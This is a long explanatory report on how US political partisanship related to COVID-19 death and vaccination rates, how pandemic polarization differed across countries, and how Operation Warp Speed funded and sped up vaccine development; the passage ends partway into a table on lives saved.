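*The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* (Kaashoek, Testa and colleagues, 2022) divides the year to February 2021 into three phases. From February to May 2020, the virus mainly struck Democratic-leaning cities with international connections, and counties close to a major airport were more likely to have an early outbreak. From June to September, it spread through the South and into rural areas. Republican counties fared somewhat worse then, but education and the share of Black residents predicted death rates better than politics did.

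More than 249,000 of the year's 462,000 deaths occurred in the third phase, from October 2020 to February 2021. The median death rate in the most Republican fifth of counties was 40% to 300% higher than in the most Democratic fifth, depending on how strict the state's rules were. Republican counties had higher death rates even under the same state rules. The association remained after adjusting for income, education, crowding, race and other differences, although the size of a county's nursing-home population was consistently the best predictor of its death rate.

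To see whether behavior explained the association, Kaashoek and colleagues added data on mask-wearing and movement to their models. The importance of a county's politics fell by about a quarter in one model and barely changed in another. They averaged the behavior data over several months, which hides how people reacted to a sudden rise in cases. Even so, their results leave much of the association unexplained.

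A study led by Neil Sehgal of the University of Maryland followed 3,109 counties until October 2021. CIDRAP's *Republican US counties saw more COVID-19 deaths* reports that counties where at least 70% of voters chose Trump in 2020 had 72.9 more deaths per 100,000 people than counties where fewer than 30% did. In a county of 50,000, that would be about 36 more deaths. Counties that gave Trump between 50% and 70% had 33.5 more deaths per 100,000. These figures are adjusted for demographics and other risks.

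Differences in vaccination explained only about 10% of the gap in Sehgal's study. In Blake (2022), *The Deadly Price of Pandemic Politics*, Sehgal argues on this basis that relying on vaccines alone was not enough. But well over half of the deaths he counted had occurred by February 2021, when most adults could not yet get a dose, so vaccination could not have explained much of the gap over the whole period, however much it mattered later.

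The difference between counties was larger after vaccines became available. An NPR analysis published in WABE's *Pro-Trump counties continue to suffer far higher COVID death tolls* found that, from May 2021, counties where Trump won at least 60% of the vote had 2.26 times the death rate of counties where Biden did. This was a simple comparison, so it cannot isolate the effect of party. *A Study of Cumulative COVID-19 Mortality Trends* found that the association between Republican votes and deaths persisted over the first 900 days of the pandemic. In Brazil, *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024) linked municipal votes for President Jair Bolsonaro to higher peaks in excess deaths.

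The governor's party was a poor predictor of a state's death rate. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs*, which covers the period to July 2022, reports that five of the ten states with the lowest adjusted death rates had Republican governors. But states where more people voted for Trump had more infections and deaths on average. Among states that Biden won, those with more doctors and fewer uninsured people had higher vaccination rates, but there was no such association among states that Trump won.

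The gap seems to open earlier in county studies than in voter studies. Republican counties had more deaths in the winter of 2020–21, but Wallace and colleagues found no higher excess mortality among Republican voters until the summer of 2021. One reason may be that the county studies compare distant regions that the virus reached at different times, while Wallace and colleagues compared voters within two states. Another may be that masks and distancing also protect neighbors, so Democrats face more danger too in a town where most residents take few precautions. Vaccines strongly protect the person who takes them against death, so once they arrived, neighbors from different parties could face very different risks.

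### Why county averages can mislead

A high death rate in Republican counties does not prove that the people who died were Republicans. Inferring individuals' behavior from their area's average is called the ecological fallacy, and it can produce large errors even when the data are accurate.

Suppose two counties have equal populations, but one is urban and 30% Republican, and the other is rural and 70% Republican. In the urban county 80% of people are vaccinated, and in the rural one 60% are, perhaps because clinics are farther away. Within each county, Republicans and Democrats are equally likely to be vaccinated. Judging by the county averages alone, vaccination falls 20 points as the Republican share rises 40 points. Extending that trend to all-Democratic and all-Republican counties would suggest that 95% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans are vaccinated, a gap of 50 points. The true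 figures for the two counties together are 74% and 66%, and that 8-point gap comes entirely from where people live.

*Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) discusses this problem using vaccination data from 3,115 US counties at the end of 2021. Vaccination clearly falls as the Republican vote rises, but the paper warns that Republican counties may have lower vaccination for reasons unrelated to their residents' politics. People of the same party may also behave differently depending on how many Republicans live around them. Surveys of individuals also found a wide party gap in vaccination, so the evidence for that gap doesn't rest on county data alone. For deaths, the only large comparison of individual Democrats and Republicans comes from Florida and Ohio.

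County figures are better suited to measuring the danger of living in a place. Sehgal stressed that some people in heavily Republican counties cannot vote or cannot leave, and that old or sick residents face the consequences of their neighbors' behavior whatever their own politics. Science Feedback's *Evidence suggests political partisanship associated with higher COVID-19 mortality rates* similarly notes that his study could not determine the politics of the people who died.

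### Whether the gap was already growing

Conservatives' health may have started to fall behind liberals' before the pandemic. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (Elder and O'Brian, 2026) used a survey that has followed a national sample of Americans since they were at school in the 1990s. In 2008–09, the liberals and conservatives in the sample were about equally healthy. By 2016–18, the most conservative people scored worse on a combined measure of weight, blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar and inflammation. About half of the gap's growth came from people who had switched between liberal and conservative, and those who became conservative were less healthy than those who became liberal.

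Death rates then diverged between 2020 and 2022, when most of the sample were between 40 and 45. Only 0.2% of very liberal members died of disease in that period, and the probability for very conservative members was 1.14 percentage points higher. COVID-19 accounted for 0.34 points of that difference and other diseases for 0.81, or about 70%. A gap also remained between liberals and conservatives in the same county, so differences in local policy or hospitals are unlikely to explain all of it.

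These estimates are imprecise because few people die in their early forties. Among very conservative members, neither the difference in COVID-19 deaths nor the difference in other deaths was statistically significant on its own. But moderates and conservatives had significantly more deaths from other diseases than very liberal members. Elder and O'Brian considered whether doctors had missed COVID-19 in some of these cases, but it was not listed as a secondary cause of death either.

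The researchers suggest declining trust in medicine as a possible explanation. In their 2024 survey of 21,751 adults, right-leaning people were less likely to trust their own doctor and follow the doctor's advice, but the differences were only about 3 points on a 100-point scale. The survey also came after the deaths, so it cannot show that distrust caused them.

Their findings weaken the case for blaming the entire gap in Florida and Ohio on differences in COVID-19 vaccination. Wallace and colleagues counted deaths from all causes, so a growing difference in heart disease or cancer deaths could have added to their 7.7 points. But such a difference is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Their sample was much older, with a median age at death of 78, and they found no significant gap among people under 65. A slow decline in conservatives' health should also have widened the gap gradually,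 but it appeared within a few months of the vaccines. Their main conclusions held when they allowed for existing trends in deaths.

Research on polarization itself provides little evidence about the death toll. Only one of the nine studies in the review by Ipekci and colleagues examined deaths. It compared deaths in 2020 with those in 2015–19 across 165 regions in 20 European countries, and found no clear link between excess deaths and the gap in trust between supporters and opponents of the government. Regions with greater political polarization may have had larger increases in deaths, but this result fell just short of statistical significance.

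One American study in the review suggests that party made more difference to vaccination intentions among people who saw politics as more polarized. Among people who perceived little polarization, Republicans' odds of intending to get vaccinated were 59% of Democrats', a difference that could have been due to chance. Among those who perceived a lot, Republicans' odds were 10% of Democrats'. But people who already rejected the vaccine may have come to see politics as more polarized.

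### How many deaths partisanship may explain

The voter study allows a rough national estimate. About 2.85 million Americans died in 2019, so around 2.1 million would normally die in nine months. If Republicans accounted for 40% of those deaths and the study's 7.7-point gap in excess death rates held nationwide, about 65,000 more Republicans died between April and December 2021 than would have died at the Democrats' excess death rate. The national gap may have been smaller, since Florida had little or no gap. If it was half as large, the estimate would be roughly 33,000 deaths.

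Another approach starts from the number of unvaccinated people who died. *Estimated preventable COVID-19-associated deaths due to non-vaccination in the United States* (Jia, Hanage and colleagues, 2023) estimates that vaccination could have prevented at least 232,000 deaths among unvaccinated adults between 30 May 2021 and 3 September 2022. The Conversation's *The role party affiliation played in getting US to grim new milestone* cites an estimate of more than 318,000 deaths among people who had access to vaccines but took none.

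Partisanship cannot explain all of those deaths, because some Democrats and independents also refused the vaccine. In October 2021, Republicans made up about 60% of unvaccinated adults in KFF's surveys. If Republicans had been vaccinated at the same rate as Democrats, about three-quarters of the unvaccinated Republicans, or about 45% of all unvaccinated adults, would have had a dose. Applying that share to the two totals gives about 100,000 and 140,000 deaths.

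| Starting point | Main assumption | Deaths linked to the party gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, April–December 2021 | The national gap was half as large as in Florida and Ohio combined | about 33,000 |
| Wallace and colleagues, April–December 2021 | The national gap was equally large | about 65,000 |
| Jia and colleagues, May 2021 – September 2022 | 45% of preventable deaths came from the party gap in vaccination | about 100,000 |
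| The Conversation, to spring 2022 | 45% of deaths among people who refused vaccines came from the same gap | about 140,000 |

A reasonable range is therefore about 30,000 to 140,000 deaths, or roughly 3% to 12% of the country's COVID-19 deaths. The evidence is stronger for the lower half of the range, which starts from the deaths of people whose party the researchers knew. The higher figures depend on assuming that unvaccinated Republicans were as likely to die as other unvaccinated people, and that party alone caused the difference in vaccination. Some Republicans would have refused the vaccine whatever their leaders said, and the highest figure also includes people who would have died even if vaccinated.

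On the other hand, all of these estimates leave out the winter before vaccines were widely available, when Republican counties already had higher death rates. They also leave out most of the Democrats and independents who caught the virus because their neighbors were unvaccinated. Comparing the parties also can't reveal deaths that the political conflict caused equally in both, for example by delaying a measure that would have protected everyone.

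## Why some countries split and others did not

In 2020, American conservatives were less cautious about the virus than liberals, and the difference was wider than researchers found in most other countries. Brazil also divided after its president dismissed the danger. In Britain and Canada, leading politicians mostly agreed about the virus at first, and politics had less influence on who took precautions, although Canada had a bitter conflict over vaccine rules in 2022. What leaders said explains this pattern better than the number of parties or general political hostility, but researchers have studied only a few countries closely.

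### How wide the gap was

*Politicization of COVID-19 health-protective behaviors in the United States* (Stroebe, vanDellen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,923 people in the United States and 51,986 in 114 other countries between March and July 2020. Participants marked their economic views on a chart that ran from left to right, and many answered follow-up questions about the virus over several months. This table shows the correlations between participants' politics and their answers. Correlations range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, and a negative figure here means that people further to the right were less cautious.

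| Follow-up answers, to July 2020 | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to be vaccinated | −0.32 | −0.07 |
| Wore a mask in public | −0.28 | 0.04 |
| Washed hands more, avoided crowds, stayed isolated | −0.23 | 0.02 |
| Believed that distancing worked | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Expected to catch the virus | −0.19 | −0.08 |

In the United States, people's politics accounted for about 8% of the variation in mask-wearing, a modest correlation of −0.28. The relationship almost disappeared in other countries, where people on the right were slightly more likely to believe that masks protected them. Stroebe and colleagues infer that something in American politics, rather than conservative beliefs in general, made conservatives less careful.

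An average across 114 countries can hide divisions, because a country where the right wears masks less can cancel out one where it wears them more. The researchers therefore looked at seven countries separately. The associations were weaker in Spain, Romania, the Netherlands, Indonesia and Greece than in the United States, but several were about as strong in Serbia and Canada. Many participants were volunteers who found the survey online or heard about it from acquaintances, so they may not represent their countries. An economic scale could also miss divisions over nationalism or distrust of elites.

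*Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys that asked about both social and economic views. The March 2020 survey covered 689 Americans, 642 Britons and 644 Canadians, all reached through the same online panel. The December survey covered another 697 Americans and 641 Britons. The next table gives the correlation between conservatism and each answer.

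| | Canada, March | UK, March | US, March | UK, December | US, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about the virus | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Perceived danger | −0.26 | −0.02 | −0.36 | −0.18 | −0.54 |
| Intended precautions | −0.17 | 0.07 | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.36 |
| Willing to be vaccinated | – | – | – | −0.06 | −0.35 |

The gap between American liberals and conservatives widened on every measure that the researchers repeated. British conservatives also came to see less danger than British liberals did, but the two groups still planned similar precautions. In March, Canada looked more like the United States than like Britain. The researchers did not repeat the study in Canada in December, so their data don't show whether the gap there also grew.

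The researchers also tested people's scientific knowledge, numeracy and willingness to question an intuitive but wrong answer. People with higher scores held fewer false beliefs in all three countries. In December, the scores still predicted false beliefs better than ideology did in Britain, but ideology had become the better predictor in the United States.

### Canada's early agreement and later conflict

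Canadian politicians gave their supporters little reason to disagree about the virus in early 2020. For *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020) collected 33,142 tweets by members of Parliament from 1 January to 28 March and read all 1,260 that mentioned COVID-19. None spread false claims about the virus or suggested that people were exaggerating the danger. Members of the three main national parties promoted distancing and hygiene about equally often. In the US Congress, by contrast, a computer program could tell the parties' tweets apart.

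Merkley and colleagues surveyed 2,499 Canadians in early April. After adjusting for ideology, age, education and other characteristics, they found no significant differences between Liberal, Conservative and New Democratic Party supporters in distancing or in how serious they thought the virus was. Interest in the virus, measured by Google searches, was also unrelated to a municipality's Conservative vote.

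Perceived severity did vary with ideology. On a scale from 0 to 1, consistently left-wing Canadians scored 0.87 and consistently right-wing ones 0.71. This helps reconcile the study with the March figures from Pennycook and colleagues, who measured ideology rather than party. It also suggests that people on the right can worry less about a virus even if they haven't heard politicians play it down. But the difference did not extend to precautions outside the home, such as avoiding crowds.

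In Canada, the agreement broke down over vaccine mandates. In the September 2021 election, Liberal Prime Minister Justin Trudeau campaigned on requiring vaccination for federal workers and for train and air passengers. The People's Party, which opposed such rules, won about 5% of the vote, up from less than 2% in 2019. In January 2022, truck drivers and other protesters drove to Ottawa after the government began requiring vaccination for truckers who crossed the US border. They blocked streets there for about three weeks, while other protesters closed border crossings. Trudeau invoked emergency powers, and police cleared the streets. Several Conservative politicians had supported the protesters, including Pierre Poilievre, who became the party's leader that September.

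By the time the convoy arrived, about four in five Canadians had received two doses, compared with fewer than two in three Americans. Canada's early consensus did not prevent a serious conflict, but the conflict peaked after most Canadians had decided to get vaccinated.

### Brazil under Bolsonaro

President Jair Bolsonaro, a right-wing populist, called COVID-19 a "little flu" in March 2020 and urged Brazilians to go back to work. In April he dismissed his health minister, who had supported distancing. State governors imposed restrictions anyway, and the Supreme Court confirmed that they could. The dispute also divided politicians on the right. One of Bolsonaro's main opponents was João Doria, the center-right governor of São Paulo, who promoted a Chinese vaccine that the president disparaged.

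Lima and colleagues compared deaths in Brazilian municipalities with their 2015–19 average. After adjusting for poverty, age, religion, health services and other differences, they found that each additional percentage point of the 2018 vote for Bolsonaro was associated with about 0.6 points more excess mortality in a municipality's peak month. A municipality that gave him 20 points more than another would therefore have about 12 more deaths in its peak month, for every 100 that would normally occur, than the other would. The pattern held for the peaks of both 2020 and 2021.

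Politics still explained little of the variation between municipalities. The models accounted for only 2% to 4% of it, partly because monthly deaths in a small town fluctuate by chance. Municipal figures also cannot show whether the people who died had voted for Bolsonaro. Lima and colleagues cite some evidence of how the deaths might have come about, linking his words and actions to less distancing and local support for him to lower vaccination.

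Bolsonaro narrowly lost the 2022 election, but Lima and colleagues found that he kept his support in the same places despite the deaths. This fits Beramendi and Rodden's argument that leaders in a divided country can perform badly without losing their voters. Still, Brazil had fully vaccinated a larger share of its people than the United States had by early 2022. A president can apparently create a gap between his supporters and everyone else without preventing high vaccination coverage.

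### Britain and South Korea

Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, was also a conservative whom many commentators called a populist, but he ordered a national lockdown in March 2020 with the opposition Labour Party's support. Pennycook and colleagues note that he mostly deferred to experts. Later resistance came largely from his own party. In December 2021, about 100 Conservative members of Parliament voted against requiring COVID-19 passes at large events, and the measure passed with Labour's votes. British voters who opposed restrictions had no obvious leader to follow in either major party.

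In South Korea, conservatives at first demanded stricter measures. They attacked the center-left president, Moon Jae-in, for refusing to bar all travelers from China in early 2020. Moon's party then won 180 of 300 seats in the April election, after the first wave had receded. In August, a conservative church whose pastor led anti-government rallies became the center of an outbreak of more than 1,000 cases. South Korea did have political conflict over the virus, but most people were already used to wearing masks against dust and disease, and neither main party campaigned against them.

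### The same endorsements in seven countries

These cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of what politicians said. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) tested that effect with 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. In August 2020, each participant read one of two plans for managing the pandemic, either one that emphasized keeping cases down and included an 18-month lockdown or one that emphasized economic recovery and included a six-month lockdown.

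The researchers randomly varied who had supposedly proposed the plan: liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts such as the World Health Organization. Participants rated their support from −3 to 3. Because of the random assignment, differences in support between the versions must come from the endorsement.

Liberals gave the plans an average rating of 1.05 when liberal politicians proposed them and 0.66 when conservative politicians did. Conservatives gave them 0.93 when conservative politicians proposed them and 0.66 when liberal politicians did. Flores and colleagues add the two differences to measure how much the endorsements polarized opinion, and get 0.63 after adjustment.

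Plans from experts and coalitions avoided most of this loss. Plans from the other side's politicians averaged 0.66, compared with 0.93 for a coalition's plans, 0.99 for experts' and 1.00 for those from a person's own side. A coalition could therefore gain support from opponents while losing almost none from its own supporters. But the plan itself mattered more than its sponsor. The stricter plan averaged 1.26 and the economic plan 0.49, a larger difference than between any two sponsors.

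The experiment measured people's opinions of a plan right after they read it, not whether they would follow the rules. The description they read also gave the experts no reputation for favoring a party. Real experts sometimes lost that advantage, as when Republicans' trust in the CDC fell.

### Whether the United States was an outlier

Endorsements polarized opinion most in Sweden (an effect of 1.13) and Italy (1.05), and hardly at all in Britain (0.04). The American effect was not significantly larger than the average, and Flores and colleagues conclude that the United States was not exceptional. In their view, dividing people into political camps is enough to make them react to who sponsors a proposal, whatever the country's party system or media.

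That conclusion is compatible with the wider American gaps in the surveys. The experiment gave people in every country similar endorsements and measured how strongly they reacted, while the surveys measured how far apart people were after months of real cues. If Swedes and Americans react equally strongly to their leaders, but American leaders disagree four times as much about the virus, the gap in public opinion would be about four times as wide in the United States.

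The experiment could also have underestimated American reactions. By August 2020, most Americans already knew where Trump and leading Democrats stood, so another endorsement may have given them little new information. The difference between the American effect and the average was not statistically significant, but it could still be real. If there were no true difference, chance would produce one at least as large as that observed about 10% of the time.

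A follow-up experiment found a much stronger effect in the United States. Around the presidential election that November, 2,463 of the American participants read a proposal about whether the country should vaccinate its own people before sending doses abroad. Democrats averaged 1.13 when Joe Biden and Democratic policymakers backed the proposal and −0.15 when Trump and Republican policymakers did. Republicans averaged 1.36 when their own party backed it and −0.05 when the Democrats did. The combined effect was 2.60, about four times the seven-country average in the first experiment. But the researchers did not repeat this test in other countries, and partisan feeling was unusually high that month, so the result cannot show that Americans react more strongly than other people.

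The British result is harder to explain if people everywhere judge plans by who sponsors them. British participants disliked the other side's politicians about as much as people in the average country did, yet their opinion of a plan hardly depended on which party sponsored it. One possible reason is that Johnson's government had already adopted lockdowns with Labour's support, so people had little reason to see lockdowns as one party's idea.

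### Which explanations fit

The explanation that best fits these cases is whether political leaders agreed with each other. Party leaders broadly agreed in Britain and Canada, disagreed in the United States, and in Brazil the president opposed his own health minister and most governors. *Did COVID-19 change the political communication of polarizing leaders*, a study of the Italian populist Matteo Salvini, also summarizes research that links a short period of agreement between American leaders around April 2020 to more similar behavior among their voters. Any effect can't have been very large, because phone data still showed a clear gap between Republican and Democratic counties that month. Leaders may also agree more readily where their voters already do, so the comparison between countries does not prove that leaders caused the difference.

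News media probably strengthened the effect of leaders' disagreement. In December 2020, Americans who trusted outlets such as Fox News held more false beliefs about the virus (a correlation of 0.48), but trust in Britain's conservative newspapers was unrelated to such beliefs (0.01). In March, trust in conservative media was less strongly linked to false beliefs in Canada than in the United States. Pennycook and colleagues caution that these correlations do not establish cause.

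The number of parties explains much less. In the seven-country experiment, the public reacted most strongly to endorsements in Sweden, which had eight parties in parliament, and barely reacted in Britain, where the two largest parties held most of the seats. Brazil had about 30 parties in its lower house and still divided over its president. But having more parties may limit the damage by giving opponents of restrictions a small party of their own. Canada's People's Party attracted some of these opponents in 2021 without either of the two largest parties having to adopt its position.

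Populist leaders responded to the virus in different ways. Trump and Bolsonaro dismissed it, as did Mexico's left-wing president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who was still encouraging families to eat out in late March 2020. But India's Narendra Modi imposed one of the world's strictest lockdowns that month. Salvini, who was in opposition, called for Italy to reopen in late February and then for it to close everything in March. What populist leaders said therefore mattered more than the fact that they were populists. Holding office probably increased the effect of their words, since a president who plays down a danger reaches the supporters of a major party and can also obstruct the national response.

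Populist parties outside government still attracted vaccine skeptics. Lima and colleagues cite a study of 21 European countries in which far-right voters were 2.7 times more likely than centrist voters to be hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for trust in institutions, so low trust does not fully explain it.

Trust seems to explain countries' overall results better than it explains why their parties diverged. In a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries and territories, Thomas Bollyky and other researchers found fewer infections where people trusted their government and each other more. But distrust cannot explain how the American split began, because Democrats and Republicans both still largely trusted public-health officials at the time.

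Hostility between political camps explains differences between individuals better than differences between countries. Flores and colleagues asked participants how much they liked, trusted and felt warm toward each side's politicians. This measure is close to affective polarization, but it covers feelings about politicians rather than ordinary voters. People who felt better about a plan's sponsor supported the plan more. The gap between feelings toward one's own side and the other side was widest in Sweden, at 2.99 points, and the United States, at 2.84. It was by far the narrowest in Brazil, at 1.22, even though the country had one of the most divisive presidents of the pandemic. The measurements were taken five months into the pandemic, so they cannot show how hostile people were beforehand.

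European comparisons give mixed results. In one study in the review by Ipekci and colleagues, vaccination rates across 26 EU countries were about 7 percentage points lower for each additional point on a ten-point polarization index, with a plausible range from almost no difference to more than 13 points. Bulgaria and Romania, which had the EU's lowest vaccination rates, also had long-standing distrust of government, so it is hard to separate the effects of distrust and polarization using national averages. The review's one study of deaths, which compared European regions, was inconclusive.

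A country can also divide in ways that a survey comparing only the left and the right could miss, as Austria did over COVID-19 vaccination. In early 2022, Austria passed a law that required nearly all adults to get vaccinated, then suspended it before enforcement began. Researchers there measured how much supporters and opponents of vaccination disliked each other, rather than how much supporters of different parties did. Between 2020 and 2022, people who felt more of this hostility were more willing to restrict the unvaccinated.

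## Operation Warp Speed

COVID-19 vaccines reached Americans within a year of the virus's discovery, faster than any earlier vaccine, even as the parties split over masks and closures. Operation Warp Speed, a federal program, paid for six vaccines before anyone knew which would work. It needed cooperation from a few agencies and companies rather than the whole public, which helps explain why party conflict barely slowed it. But the program had no comparable plan for persuading people to get vaccinated.

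### Six vaccines at once

The Trump administration announced the program on 15 May 2020. The health and defense secretaries oversaw it. Moncef Slaoui, a former vaccine executive, was chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna ran operations. According to HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, health officials led vaccine development, while military staff worked with the CDC and other health agencies on supply, production and distribution.

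Officials narrowed more than 100 possible vaccines to 14 and eventually backed six. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, lists their criteria in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). A vaccine needed promising early data and had to be able to enter a large trial between July and November 2020. Its maker had to show it could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

The six vaccines were of three types. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make the virus's spike protein so that the immune system learns to recognize it. AstraZeneca and Janssen (part of Johnson & Johnson) delivered similar instructions inside a modified virus that cannot reproduce. Novavax and Sanofi-GSK used the protein itself, an older method already used for hepatitis B vaccines. All three types saved time because they did not require growing the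 pandemic virus.

Backing different types of vaccine protected the program against a flaw shared by all vaccines of one type. Suppose each of the six vaccines had a 40% chance of success. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 95% (1 − 0.6⁶). If the two vaccines of each type always succeeded or failed together, that chance would drop to 78% (1 − 0.6³). If all six were of one type and always succeeded or failed together, it would be 40%, the same as for a single vaccine.

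Companies usually finish one stage of testing before paying for the next, because large trials are expensive and many vaccines fail. Under Warp Speed they combined or overlapped the stages and began large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running. HHS said this raised "the financial risk, but not the product risk." Every company still checked safety and immune response in a small group before starting a trial with thousands of people.

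The government also paid for factory space, vials and syringes. It gave Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer, about $628 million to reserve and expand capacity. By December 2020 the government had used the Defense Production Act to give 18 supply contracts priority over suppliers' other orders. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at vaccine plants, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians.

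This haste caused problems. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) reports that the priority orders were beginning to crowd out makers of other medicines, including seasonal flu vaccine. Emergent had so few qualified staff that the military lent it quality-control workers. In March 2021 a Johnson & Johnson laboratory in the Netherlands found that Emergent's Baltimore plant had contaminated a batch of Janssen's vaccine with ingredients from AstraZeneca's, ruining up to 15 million doses.

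### What the money bought

The government initially ordered 100 million doses of each vaccine. The table lists the terms GAO found in those contracts, along with what became of each vaccine in the United States.

| Company | Type | First production award | When the government paid | FDA authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion, July 2020 | On delivery, after authorization | 11 December 2020 |
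| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion, August 2020 | At production milestones | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Modified virus | $1 billion, August 2020 | At production milestones | 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion, July 2020 | At production milestones | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Modified virus | $1.2 billion, October 2020 | At production milestones | None |
| Sanofi-GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion, July 2020 | At production milestones | None |

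Pfizer took no federal money for development and would have borne the loss if its vaccine had failed. It charged $19.50 a dose. Moderna charged $12.25, plus a $3 bonus for winning authorization by the end of January 2021, but it had received hundreds of millions of dollars for its trials. In return for early funding, the other five companies let officials into their plants and agreed that if they abandoned a vaccine, they would license the technology so that another firm could make it for the government.

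Federal agencies had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. The $20 billion is about 1% of the $2 trillion CARES Act, the main relief law of March 2020. By April 2021 the government had ordered 1.2 billion doses, including 200 million that the Biden administration added in February.

The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The first arrived in December. Companies had released 63.7 million doses, or 21% of the goal, by 31 January and 226 million, or 75%, by 29 March. Output had tripled by then, from about 8 million doses a week in the winter to 24 million. Officials had also hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose.

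Pfizer's success makes it hard to say how much the program sped up the vaccines. Pfizer's vaccine was the first the FDA authorized, and its partner BioNTech had German government funding, but Pfizer also had a guaranteed American buyer. The program probably made more difference to Moderna, a small company that had never brought a product to market. Even with Moderna, the program built on earlier public research, including a military grant of up to $24.6 million in 2013 for the company's mRNA technology.

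### Why party conflict barely slowed it

Inventing a vaccine was a best-shot task, meaning one success was enough. Governors who opposed closures and people who refused to wear masks could not make Moderna's trial fail. The trials needed volunteers, but even the largest planned to enroll only about 60,000.

Such tasks usually suffer because everyone waits for someone else to take the risk. A company that spent heavily on a vaccine could lose the money if the vaccine failed or a rival finished first. Operation Warp Speed's contracts removed much of that risk, so companies did not need to be public-spirited to take part.

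The program also avoided a separate fight over money. Congress passed its early relief laws by overwhelming margins in March 2020, before the program existed. By HHS's count, they included almost $10 billion for developing vaccines and treatments. When costs rose, officials drew on other relief funds. The Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Funding for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021) explains that the health secretary could move some of this money between accounts. The news site STAT reported in 2021 that the administration had taken about $10 billion from a fund meant for hospitals and other health providers.

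The program also served Trump's political interests. He was campaigning on the economy, which closures hurt, and a vaccine promised a way out of the pandemic without them. Democrats had long supported public spending on vaccines. When Biden took office, he dropped the program's name but kept the partnership and most of its leadership structure. The parties didn't fight over the program both because of the kind of task it was and because their interests overlapped to an unusual degree.

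### The dispute over a rushed vaccine

The program still depended on the FDA's judgement, which became an election issue. In August 2020 Trump accused the "deep state" at the FDA of delaying vaccine trials until after the vote. His suggestion that a vaccine might be ready in October then deepened fears of a rushed approval. Those fears were reasonable, because the FDA had already authorized hydroxychloroquine on weak evidence and its commissioner had just exaggerated the benefits of plasma.

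Leading Democrats responded by distinguishing trust in a vaccine from trust in the president. Biden said in September that he trusted vaccines and scientists but not Trump. Kamala Harris, his running mate, said in October that she would be first in line if doctors recommended a vaccine, but would not take one on Trump's word. New York and a group of western states set up panels to check the FDA's decisions.

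Legislators of both parties tweeted about political pressure and vaccine safety. Engel-Rebitzer and colleagues found that this topic made up 4.6% of the content of Democrats' vaccine tweets and 3.9% of Republicans', a difference that was not statistically significant. Their method groups tweets by the words they contain, so it cannot distinguish warnings about pressure from assurances that there was none.

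The companies had their own reason to worry, since a vaccine that people distrusted would be hard to sell. On 8 September nine drug makers, including the developers of all six of the program's vaccines, jointly pledged to seek authorization only after a large trial had shown that a vaccine was safe and effective.

The FDA had said in June that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases. On 6 October it published further guidance that companies should follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose, because serious side effects usually appear within weeks. The White House had held up this guidance, and Trump called it a "political hit job" when it was published.

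The two-month rule effectively prevented authorization before the election. Pfizer's large trial began on 27 July, with doses three weeks apart. A participant who joined on the first day would not complete two months of follow-up after the second dose until mid-October, and most participants joined later. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November, six days after the election, and met the two-month safety requirement later that month.

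Trump accused Pfizer and the FDA of holding back the news to hurt him. Pfizer had planned to examine its results after 32 infections among participants, but agreed with the FDA to wait for at least 62, and had 94 by the time it looked. The change made the result more reliable, but the timing was bound to look suspicious to Trump's supporters.

Political pressure on the FDA continued until it authorized Pfizer's vaccine. *The Washington Post* reported that on 11 December the White House chief of staff told the FDA's commissioner to authorize the vaccine that day or resign. The commissioner disputed this account. The FDA's outside advisers had already endorsed the vaccine in a public meeting, so the pressure could have sped up the authorization by hours at most.

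GAO found that the first two authorizations were based on trials that showed about 95% efficacy and included roughly two months of safety monitoring. These trials provided strong evidence of short-term benefit but could not reveal very rare harms. In April 2021, federal agencies paused use of Janssen's vaccine after six cases of a dangerous blood clot among nearly 7 million recipients. A trial of 60,000 people would probably have missed a risk that small even if it had run for years.

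Democratic leaders' doubts probably contributed to the fall in Democrats' willingness to get vaccinated that September. But those leaders had made their support depend on scientists' approval, which gave their voters a reason to accept the vaccine once scientists approved it. The state panels endorsed Pfizer's vaccine within days of the FDA's decision.

### Where the design ended

The program planned manufacturing in detail but left vaccination largely to states and local health departments. Before the first injections, the CDC had made only about $340 million available to help them prepare. State and local officials told GAO that they often did not know how many doses would arrive or when. In January 2021 the health secretary urged states to open vaccination to everyone aged 65 or over, but some local departments had no plan for doing so.

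Money to persuade people to get vaccinated came later still. The relief law of December 2020 gave the CDC $8.75 billion for vaccination programs. According to the Congressional Research Service, another $1 billion specifically for building confidence in vaccines followed in March 2021, ten months after Operation Warp Speed began.

Supply soon stopped being the main obstacle. Daily vaccinations peaked at more than 3 million in mid-April 2021, just as every adult became eligible, and fell below 1 million by July, with uptake divided along party lines.

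### How many lives the vaccines saved

Estimates of the lives vaccines saved compare actual deaths with those in a model of the pandemic without vaccines. These estimates vary enormously, partly because they cover different places and periods.

| Estimate | Place and period | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
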